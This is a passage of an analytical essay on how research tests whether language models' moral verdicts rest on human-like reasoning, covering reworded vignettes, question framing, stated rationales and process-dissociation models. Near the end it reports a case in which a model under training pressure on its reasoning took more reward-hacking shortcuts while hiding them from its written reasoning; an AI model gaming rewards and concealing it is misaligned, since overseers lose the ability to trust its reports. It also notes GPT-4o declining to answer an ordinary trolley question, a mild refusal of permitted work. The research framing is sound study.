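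Training may impose a lower limit than memory does. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes a study in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Suppose a model needs 100 exposures to store a verdict and each vignette takes 50 tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Morris and colleagues give for one recent model, could then teach it 3 billion verdicts if the text consisted entirely of vignettes. That would cover 31 features.

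A large language model could easily store the vignettes in published comparisons. The 464 average ratings that Dillion and colleagues tried to predict contain fewer than 5,000 bits at about 10 bits each, so 1,300 parameters could hold them, or one fifty-millionth of a 70-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more text than they could memorize began to learn general patterns instead, but they had carefully removed duplicates from that text. Well-known vignettes appear on many web pages, so a model could generalize well about most things and still have memorized the trolley problem.

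Shieber also argues that a transcript of a good conversation proves little to someone who didn't choose the questions, because the designers may have prepared the system for exactly those questions. Published vignettes have the same weakness, since a system may have been prepared for them even if nobody intended it.

New vignettes can do much better. Suppose there are 50 relevant features, and therefore about 10¹⁵ vignettes, half of them wrong. A table with 2.5 × 10¹¹ verdicts covers about 0.02 percent of these. On 100 vignettes chosen at random it would be guessing nearly every time, and its chance of getting 90 or more right would be less than 1 in 10¹⁶. (If 80 percent of the vignettes were permissible, a system could score about 80 by calling everything permissible, so the researcher would have to balance the set.)

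However, this excludes only a table with a separate entry for each vignette. If people's verdicts depend on only 10 of the 50 features, a system could pass the test on any number of new vignettes by detecting those 10 and looking up the verdict in a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. The user of Levesque's Book C similarly breaks the problem down only far enough for lookup to work. If, as Dillion and colleagues suggest, moral verdicts depend heavily on a few features, such a system is a realistic alternative, though detecting features like consent in ordinary prose would itself be an achievement.

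A model that does well on enough new vignettes must be compressing what it learned and applying it to unfamiliar cases. People presumably do that too, but the rule and the weighted sum in the trolley example are different procedures even though both are compressed. Evidence from everyday use has the same limit. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models' success in deciding which requests to answer, for millions of users, is itself evidence of skill in a certain kind of normative reasoning. Stored answers can't easily explain success on that scale. But users don't choose their requests to distinguish one way of generalizing from another, so even a vast number of requests may not rule out the important rival explanations.

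### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, gave this view its current form for morality in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the proposal through an interview with Joshua May, a philosopher in the group. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it.

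Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing competence the *facsimile problem*, which is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the problem differently, saying that the design of language models does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) emphasizes that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

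These descriptions call for different tests. New cases can show whether a model is repeating familiar answers, and rewording can show whether its commitments are stable. Neither test settles whether the reasoning a model writes out resembles the process that produces its answers, because a model could pass both even if the two were quite different.

The group proposes adversarial tests, which use questions that are new to the models and designed to mislead a system that guesses what people want to hear. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of cases that could serve this purpose. A man is infertile but does not know it, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone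 knows and consents. A system that reacts to the mention of a father-in-law and a pregnancy might condemn both.

If a model condemns only the first version, though, the pair does not show why, because the versions differ in whether there is sex, whether anyone deceives the husband and whether everyone consents. To find out which difference affects the verdict, a researcher would need intermediate cases, such as a donation through a clinic that the couple's doctor and the father keep secret.

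Other tests in the proposal are meant to provide positive evidence of competence. Researchers would vary the details of a question, some morally relevant and some not. May's example is lying to one's spouse. People usually accept the lie if it is part of a surprise party, but whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no moral difference. A competent model's verdict should therefore depend on the reason for the lie but not on the day. The group would also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats to check that the answers stay the same. May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current models have moral competence, but future ones might.

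Researchers can test other behavior besides verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most evaluations use scenarios in which the morally relevant features are already highlighted, so a model doesn't have to find them. Their method tests whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, say what reasons they provide, combine them into a judgment and notice when it needs more information. A system that had only learned which verdict goes with which kind of story might fail at several of these tasks.

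*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* goes on to challenge the model's argument step by step, on the theory that a facsimile should fail when someone questions the particular inferences it relies on. The challenges would expose a system that had learned only the verdicts and the usual reasons for them. But training data is full of objections and replies, so a system could learn to defend an argument convincingly without having used it to reach the verdict.

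Even a perfect score on all these tests would not show that a model reasons about morality the way humans do. Competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, requires a model to respond to the right considerations, and Block's Martians could do that too. The difference between competence and human moral cognition may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's advice.

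## Whether language models still match people when cases and questions change

Most of the tests described so far are proposals, but several research groups have already changed familiar vignettes or asked people and models more than one question about them. In each comparison with people, some of the models' answers differed from the human ones, even when the original verdicts had matched almost perfectly.

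### Similar words, different acts

Schröder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's correlation of .95 with people depended on scenarios whose wording was common in its training data. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios, put them in the same format and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. In a scenario about someone who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, for example, they changed "shame" to "shave".

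The researchers recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each, after seeing some examples with ratings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model which its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

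| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The rewording moved people's average from one side of zero to the other in 8 of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's average stayed on the same side in all 30.

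| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
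| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | Paying off debts before buying food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini looks a lot like the imaginary system that compared the wording of kidney vignettes and ignored whether Ann had agreed. Schröder and colleagues argue roughly the same about language models in general, saying that they generalize to similar text and not to similar meanings. The last row doesn't quite fit this account, because GPT-4o-mini still disapproved of killing rats but much less than of killing cats, so it was not ignoring every small change.

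The conclusion is also weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with their ratings of the originals at .80 and .83, compared with .54 for people, but neither model's difference from people was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Another test did find that the relationship between new and old ratings required separate lines for people and each of these models. So both models probably differ from people here, but less than the OpenAI models do. Centaur did about as well as ordinary Llama, which suggests that its extra training on human responses made little difference on these scenarios.

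The fall in the correlations probably overstates the change. People's average ratings for the 30 original scenarios were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3, which makes high correlations easy to get. Many of the reworded scenarios had averages near zero, where a high correlation requires finer distinctions. The average change in rating is a better measure here because it directly compares each rater's answers to the two versions.

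Some of the new scenarios are also bizarre. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, a man prevents his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, with the average standard deviation of their ratings rising from 1.6 to 2.2 points. A model might have taken "mosquito" for a mistake and rated the more likely sentence instead. That would have gone against the instructions, which warned that strange words were not errors, but correcting apparent mistakes is often a sensible way to read. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also barely changed its ratings when the new wording was ordinary, as in the scenarios about rightfully convicted prisoners and buying food for one's children.

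All four models are old by late 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) may come closest. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten scenarios, each written in two wordings with the same meaning. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. But GPT-4o-mini wrongly kept its verdict when the meaning changed, and a model that does this could easily pass a test where the meaning stays the same. GPT-5's correlation of .97 with people on a set of scenarios that was half new is somewhat more relevant, because it makes it less likely that the newer models depend on recalling particular scenarios. However, that set wasn't designed to separate wording from meaning.

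### Different ways of asking

Researchers can also keep the case the same and change the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reexamined a finding that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering gave more utilitarian verdicts than GPT-4o, which has no such training. The original study had reminded the models of the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich asked GPT-4o this question 100 times. The model answered "yes" 14 times and refused or gave no clear answer 69 times.

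When Himmelreich asked instead whether it was "morally permissible" to pull the lever, GPT-4o said yes 99 percent of the time. Describing the scenario rather than naming it raised the figure to 100 percent. He attributes the low figure for the original question to safety training that makes the model reluctant to give advice, not to a moral objection. That low figure was also unstable, since the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original question 30 percent of the time nine days earlier.

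Most people approve of pulling the lever, so whether GPT-4o matches them depends on the question. A match can also disappear when the question changes. GPT-4o-mini said yes to the trolley problem however Himmelreich worded it, including in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". On the footbridge version, in which the bystander would have to push someone, it nearly always said no, but it said yes 92 percent of the time when asked whether pushing was morally permissible.

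Himmelreich treats the wordings as different ways of measuring the same disposition, but an act can be permissible without being what one should do, so someone could consistently answer yes to the question about permissibility and no to the question about what one should do. Because the study had no human participants, it can't show how much of the shift people would share. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that even seemingly irrelevant formatting can dramatically change a model's output. It also cites work in which careful prompts brought some models close to the spread of human answers. A published match therefore holds for a model with a particular prompt, and further tests are needed to learn whether it holds for the model more generally.

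### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues kept the case and the question the same but also asked for a reason. Their 500 items came from an existing benchmark, with 100 in each of five categories: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item. In the first three categories, people and models also chose the reason for their verdict from a fixed list.

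In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. When raters could name moral principles for these items, people most often named keeping promises, which the models named much less often.

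For questions that allowed several principles, the researchers divided the number that both raters chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one rater picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of .33. For questions with a single answer, the researchers counted how often two raters agreed.

| Grounds | Two people | A person and a model |
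|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs (overlap) | .42 | .35 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | .27 | .24 |
| Status of the excuse (agreement) | .63 | .54 |
| Reason about justice (agreement) | .73 | .65 |

The overlap between two people was only .42, so .35 between a person and a model is not as low as it sounds for models that gave the majority's verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. Across the four rows, the figure for a person and a model is 83 to 89 percent of the figure for two people. If an overlap of .35 showed that models and people judge in different ways, an overlap of .42 would nearly show the same about any two annotators. The right-hand column also combines the three leading models with four smaller ones whose verdicts matched people's less well, so it doesn't show how far the leading models alone were from people.

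The contrast remains, and its direction is the same in all four rows. The leading models agreed with one another about principles for everyday wrongs far more (.69) than people did. They also tended to differ from people in the same way, whereas people with different reasons tend to differ in their own ways. Machidon and colleagues also found that Claude and Gemini matched people's verdicts equally well, yet Gemini's mix of grounds was considerably further from people's than Claude's was. Some of this may come from how the models understood the labels, since an excuse that mentions a stolen car is both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing.

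*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also found that models relied more heavily than people on a small set of values when both gave reasons in their own words. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Models and people shared nine of their ten most-mentioned values, but the top ten made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and 35 percent of people's. Autonomy made up 22 percent of the models' mentions and under 6 percent of people's.

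One would expect a wider range from the humans, because each dilemma had about 32 comments from many different people, while the model answers came from repeatedly asking a few models. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models read versions that another model had rewritten to disguise their source. The difference in verdicts is harder to attribute to the range of commenters, because the models were supposed to reproduce that range. They came close when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were about evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was off by about 34 percentage points, and even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time.

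### A whistleblower's motives

Asking for a reason invites self-justification, so it may be more informative to ask about something else that a moral judgment usually involves, such as what the person in the story wanted. Wu and Dreher (2026) did this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a scenario about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either says nothing, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells an outside regulator or goes to a newspaper.

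Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already answered questions for another study, with each person judging one of these versions. They rated the doctor on 16 character traits and rated four kinds of motive: duty, wanting to help others, self-interest, and wanting to harm the colleague, which the researchers call a competitive motive. Wu and Dreher collected ratings on the same six-point scales from five models, with 200 simulated respondents for each version and each human group. The prompts gave each simulated respondent an age, a gender and student status to resemble the human samples.

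The models ranked the doctor's character across the four versions much as people did. Their correlations with the smaller human group were .90 to .95, though each was calculated from only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of .92 even though it rated a silent doctor and one who went to the newspaper almost identically. The next table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud in any way rather than staying silent.

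| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they did not think the doctor had a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected a stronger wish to harm. Every model rated the wish to help higher when the doctor reported the fraud. The smallest increase, 0.65, lies above the 95 percent confidence interval for people (−0.50 to 0.48). The results for the wish to harm are less uniform, because Gemini-2.5-Pro's increase of 0.49 falls within the human interval (0.28 to 1.05). Averaged over the whole design, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower.

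The ratings also related to each other differently in people and models. People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate the doctor's character lower, but this relation was significantly weaker in four of the five models. The models' use of the scale may partly explain this. Between 45 and 71 percent of their responses gave the highest possible score to all three questions about duty, and ratings clustered near the top of a scale have little room to vary together.

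Stretching or shifting the models' ratings would not remove the main difference, because people's ratings of helpfulness did not increase where the models' ratings clearly did. But each respondent rated motives and character in a single response, so the data do not show that people or models first worked out a motive and then used it to judge character. Wu and Dreher say their results concern the pattern of the judgments, not the mechanisms behind them, and they leave open whether the difference comes from the training text, later training, the prompt or the use of the scale. They studied only one scenario and did not register their analyses in advance.

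People and models could rate the doctor's motives differently even if they follow the same procedure. Suppose both infer the doctor's motives from assumptions about whistleblowers, then use that inference to evaluate the doctor. If the models had learned from their training text that whistleblowers are usually selfless, their ratings of the motives would differ from people's. It is also possible that the models follow an entirely different procedure.

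### Reasons as evidence of process

A model's rationale, the reason it states for a verdict, may not be what produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat rationales as the grounds a rater expresses, and don't use them to establish how the rater reached the verdict. The same caution applies to people, since Haidt's participants kept condemning harmless incest after they had run out of reasons.

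A rationale that a language model writes can influence its verdict only if the rationale comes first, because the model computes the verdict from the text that precedes it.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, and asked them to give reasons either before or after choosing. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about outcomes (consequentialist), such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties or fairness (deontological). The share of reasons about outcomes exceeded the share about duties or fairness by 0.05 when the reasons came before the choice and by 0.23 when they came after.

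Whether the models reasoned before or after choosing changed their choices as well as their reasons. On a scale on which 1 means always saving the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Because the two sets of reasons accompany partly different choices, the difference between them doesn't show that either set is false, or that models decide in one way and justify themselves in another. Oddly, the models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, even though they talked less about outcomes in that condition.

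Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterward. For instance, models that more often mentioned saving the most lives also more often saved the larger group, and this relation was stronger when the reasons came first. They suggest that reasoning written before a choice more faithfully reflects how a model decides, but acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. Because the relation comes from comparing models, it also doesn't show whether a particular reason affected a particular choice.

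Madur's experiment varied whether the models reasoned at length before answering. Turning this reasoning on changed the verdict in 1 to 9 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory that the model said it was applying in 9 to 19 percent. The models chose among six theories but only two verdicts, so the theories had more room to vary, and the difference is limited evidence that the verdicts had some basis other than the stated theory. Asking the same question three times with the same settings produced more than one theory in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, but that inconsistency also gives little reason to think the models were reporting a settled method.

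Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through obeying social rules at stage 4, to applying universal principles at stage 6. They collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models, and had other models assign each response a stage. About 86 percent of the responses were at stage 5 or 6, where the researchers would expect about 20 percent of human responses. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, often combined high-stage reasoning with choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

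Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. For most models, the stated reasoning and the choice were broadly consistent. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, so it is doubtful that a choice by itself has a stage. Nor does a constant stage show that a model ignores the details of a dilemma, since a philosopher might appeal to universal principles in all six dilemmas and still reason about each one. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring might be circular, because training rewards the kind of language Kohlberg ranked highest, and that their results can't prove what training did.

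Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case where developers had a separate measure of what a model was doing. The case concerns *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score on a task through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. By the end of the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions had increased by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning had become 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

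Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause.

The tasks in that run were not moral dilemmas, and the reasoning still mentioned most of the shortcuts. But one finding applies to moral verdicts too, which is that training can change a model's account of its behavior separately from the behavior. The people who rate responses for training presumably like respectable reasons, so a model could learn to talk about dignity and fairness whether or not anything corresponding to them affects its verdicts. Reading the rationales more closely would not reveal this, because rationales that reflect what affected the verdict would read the same as those that don't.

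A rationale is still useful as a prediction. If a model's rationale for condemning an act is that someone broke a promise, a researcher can remove the promise from the vignette and leave everything else alone. If the verdict stays the same, the promise was not necessary for it, whatever the rationale. If the verdict changes, that change is evidence for the rationale. Few comparisons of people and models include this test. Machidon and colleagues, for example, recorded which principles each rater chose but did not edit the cases.

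### Learning from a mismatch and from a match

If two systems receive the same text and go through the same steps with the same stored information, they will give the same answers, apart from random variation. So when their answers to the same text differ by more than random variation can explain, either the steps or the stored information must differ. We can conclude this without a list of rival procedures, but we can't conclude that the procedures differ, because the difference could be in the stored information alone.

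Whether two people's answers match doesn't establish whether they used the same procedure. For example, a pupil multiplying 23 by 14 might use the school method but misremember 3 × 4 as 13. She would get 93 instead of 92 for 23 × 4, add 230 and arrive at 323. A classmate who used the same method correctly would get 322, as would a third pupil who used the old method of halving and doubling.

GPT-4o-mini's rating of the mosquito scenario could have gone wrong in several ways. The word "mosquito" may have had no effect on the features the model extracted from the sentence. The model may have treated the word as a mistake for "neighbor". Or it may have represented the mosquito correctly but given too much weight to the usual verdict on closing doors in someone's face. A researcher could begin to separate these explanations by asking the model who was trying to get into the elevator. If it answered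 "a neighbor", the error would probably lie in how it reads the sentence, and it might still weigh moral considerations exactly as people do. GPT-4o's reluctance to advise on pulling the lever seems to arise later, between whatever verdict the model would otherwise have given and the words it produces.

A mismatch with an average is also weaker evidence than a mismatch with every person. GPT-4o-mini's rating of −3.28 for the mosquito was about two standard deviations below the human average, so a few participants may well have given similar ratings. People disagree about many cases, and psychologists don't usually conclude that they have different kinds of moral cognition. To be evidence that a model has a different kind of moral cognition, its differences from people should be larger than the differences among people, or form a pattern that no person shows. The averages that most studies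 publish can't show whether any participant answered the whole set as GPT-4o-mini did.

A match with human verdicts counts against a rival explanation only if that explanation predicted a mismatch. Suppose a researcher believes that a model must be comparing wording, applying a rule about consent or adding up weighted features, and considers the three equally likely. The model's verdicts on a set of reworded vignettes would have a 5 percent chance of matching people's if it compares wording, and a 90 percent chance if it does either of the other two.

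| Explanation | Before the test | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares wording | 33% | 3% | 83% |
| Applies a rule | 33% | 49% | 9% |
| Adds weighted features | 33% | 49% | 9% |

The match nearly rules out the comparison of wording as an explanation. It leaves the rule and the weighted sum equally likely, and testing another thousand vignettes on which they predict the same verdicts would not distinguish them. The probabilities also depend on the researcher having thought of every explanation. For example, the table omits the possibility that the model corrects apparent typing errors, which would also make it fail many of the same vignettes.

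Newer models may well do better on Schröder and colleagues' scenarios. If one of them rated the mosquito, the prisoners and the rats as people do, the researchers' argument about similar wording would no longer apply to that model. Like the rule and the weighted sum, it would be responding to what a vignette means, and the scenarios would not show how it turns that meaning into a verdict.

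## How many cases, and which, would narrow the explanations

The eight trolley vignettes described earlier combine three yes-or-no features and allow 256 verdict functions. Each answer a system gives halves the number of functions that still fit, so four answers leave 16 and all eight leave one. Even then, the system could be using any of several procedures to compute that function.

Suppose the bystander in all eight vignettes was a passing stranger, and nobody asked about a bystander who works for the railway. Adding the bystander's job as a fourth feature makes 16 cases and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 verdict functions. The eight answers give no information about railway workers, so 2⁸ = 256 functions still fit. Under one of them the job makes no difference, and under another it reverses every verdict. Repeating the eight vignettes with new names and places would not eliminate any of the 256.

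With k yes-or-no features and m different cases tested, the number of functions that still fit is

2^(2ᵏ − m)

If a researcher tested half of the 1,024 cases that ten features produce, 2⁵¹² functions, or about 10¹⁵⁴, would still fit the results. Researchers generalize from samples anyway, often rightly, but only by assuming something about the system. Suppose a researcher knew that a system adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Such a system can produce only 104 of the 256 possible verdict patterns on three features. If it called the act wrong only when the harm was a means and the person had not consented, its verdicts could extend to railway workers in just 20 ways instead of 256. But the researcher would then be using knowledge of the procedure to work out the verdict function, while the disputed inference is from the verdict function to the procedure.

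### Systems that remember earlier questions

The counts so far are for verdicts that don't depend on earlier questions. But in a conversation, someone who has just condemned one lie may judge the next more harshly. The mathematician Edward Moore studied the general problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output. The next state depends on the input and the current state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine.

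Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines, because some other machine would have given the same outputs up to that point and different ones later. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone presses two buttons for an hour and finds that 1 turns a light on and 0 turns it off. A two-state machine would behave like this, and so would a more complicated one that behaves differently only after someone presses 1 four times in a row.

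A finite test is enough if we know the maximum number of states a rival can have. Suppose a rival to the two-state lamp has at most n states, so the two have at most n + 2 between them. We first sort these states into two groups by whether the light is on or off. We then split any group in which the same button sends some states to one group and some to another, and repeat. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends within n rounds. If no series of n presses tells two states apart, a longer series won't either.

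An experimenter who knows that the device has at most four states therefore needs to try only the 2⁴ = 16 series of four presses, resetting the device before each series. If it behaves like the lamp in all of them, it always will. A shorter test would not be enough. Suppose the fourth press of 1 turns the rival's light off and returns it to its starting state. This rival has four states (off, and on after one, two or three presses of 1), and no series of three presses would distinguish it from the lamp.

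Once the experimenter is sure of the lamp's behavior, that behavior also determines the smallest machine that could produce it, apart from the names of the states. Anything that behaves like the lamp must have at least one state in which the light is on and one in which it is off, but it may have more. A device could alternate between two "on" states every time someone pressed 1, and no series of presses would reveal this if both states led to the same outputs. The presses also wouldn't reveal whether the states are positions of a spring or charges in a chip.

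This is a real but modest inference from behavior to what is inside a system. If a system judges a lie more harshly after hearing about another lie, something must differ between the two situations. In a language model, the difference may be only in the text of the conversation, which is part of the input for every new answer. When researchers present each vignette in a new conversation, the model has no earlier vignettes to remember, so Moore's results add nothing to the verdict function.

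The test also quickly becomes impractical as the device's memory grows. A device with only 20 bits of memory can have about a million states, so it could imitate the lamp until the millionth press. A limit on storage, like the one Shieber used against lookup tables, makes a finite test possible in principle but is far too loose to make the test feasible.

Experimenters can't always reset what they are testing. Researchers can open a new conversation with a language model, but a person who has read one dilemma may judge the next one differently. Moore showed that for some machines, an experimenter with only one copy can never find out which state it started in, because the first input destroys the evidence. It is easier to find out which state the machine ends up in. Ginsburg's *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment* estimates how long a series of inputs must be to do this from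 any starting state. In general, his bounds are slightly less than n² inputs for a machine with n distinguishable states.

### Dilemmas that separate two inclinations

Which cases researchers choose often matters more than how many. Suppose two people each reject harm in 40 percent of dilemmas where rejecting it costs lives, and so get the same score. These dilemmas are *incongruent*, meaning that concern for outcomes favors the harm and aversion to harm opposes it. *Understanding responses to moral dilemmas* notes that every "utilitarian" answer to such a dilemma is automatically one fewer "deontological" answer, so the two kinds of judgment depend on each other. Patil et al. stress that the two underlying processes need not be opposites in this way.

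Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied process dissociation to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. The method adds *congruent* dilemmas, in which the harm would not bring a greater benefit, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both oppose it. U is the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and D is the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for outcomes does not. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm.

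In an incongruent dilemma, the person rejects the harm only if concern for outcomes does not decide and aversion to harm does. In a congruent dilemma, the person rejects it if either one decides. The two rejection rates are therefore

R(incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

R(congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first from the second gives U, and rearranging the first gives D:

U = R(congruent) − R(incongruent)

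D = R(incongruent) / (1 − U)

| | Rejects harm, incongruent | Rejects harm, congruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 90% | .9 − .4 = .5 | .4 / .5 = .8 |
| Second person | 40% | 60% | .6 − .4 = .2 | .4 / .8 = .5 |

The first person has a stronger concern for outcomes and a stronger aversion to harm than the second. In incongruent dilemmas these differences cancel out, so the two people would look alike even after a thousand more. More congruent dilemmas would help tell them apart. With ten per person, the difference between 90 and 60 percent is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance, but with 40 it is more than three.

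The formulas depend on some strong assumptions. One is that U and D are the same in both kinds of dilemma, although people may pay less attention to outcomes when less is at stake. Another is that concern for outcomes takes precedence, so aversion to harm decides only when concern for outcomes does not. If the order is reversed, the rejection rate is D for incongruent dilemmas and D + (1 − D) × U for congruent ones. Both people then have a D of .4 and differ only in U, which is .83 for the first and .33 for the second. Both versions fit the four percentages perfectly, so the percentages can't establish whether these two people differ in their aversion to harm.

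In Conway and Gawronski's experiments, giving people a second mental task while they judged lowered U but did not affect D, and an intervention meant to increase empathy raised D but did not affect U. Suppose distraction lowers the first person's U from .5 to .3 and leaves D at .8. The rejection rates become 56 percent for incongruent dilemmas and 86 percent for congruent ones. In the reversed version, D would have to rise from .4 to .56 and U fall from .83 to .68 to produce the same rates. It is simpler to suppose that distraction affects one parameter, which is a reason to prefer the original order, though hardly a conclusive one. More verdicts under the original conditions would not have provided this reason, which depends on seeing what an intervention changes.

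The formulas also assume that people accept the harm when neither inclination determines their answer. But some people may prefer to do nothing in any dilemma. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues added this general preference for inaction to the model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*. To measure it, they needed dilemmas in which a moral norm requires someone to act. A person who rejects harm because of a norm should favor acting in these dilemmas, while a person who merely dislikes acting should still favor doing nothing.

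### When a good fit should persuade

Process dissociation estimates two quantities from two percentages. It can fit any two percentages exactly as long as the person rejects harm at least as often in congruent dilemmas as in incongruent ones, so an exact fit is almost no evidence for the model. The model that adds inaction estimates three quantities from responses to four kinds of dilemma, so some patterns of responses would not fit it.

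Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a good fit should increase a reader's confidence in a theory only if the reader knows which results the theory could not have fit, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely in the first place. A weighted sum with adjustable weights, for instance, cannot fit 152 of the 256 patterns of verdicts on the trolley vignettes, but this puts it at serious risk of failure only if people were likely to produce one of those 152. Suppose anyone familiar with people could have predicted that their verdicts would follow one of ten patterns, all of which a weighted sum can produce. The sum was then certain to fit, so its success is no evidence that people add up weights.

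In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) says that a test of a theory is strong only if it was plausible that the theory would fail. By this standard, the scenarios on which GPT-3.5 reached its correlation of .95 were a weak test of whether it judges as people do, and Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios were a stronger test.

### Theories built to mimic each other

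Even a strong test can't distinguish two theories constructed to make the same predictions. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people who imagine a scene use something like a picture or a set of sentence-like descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that psychologists could not tell from behavior which of the two people use.

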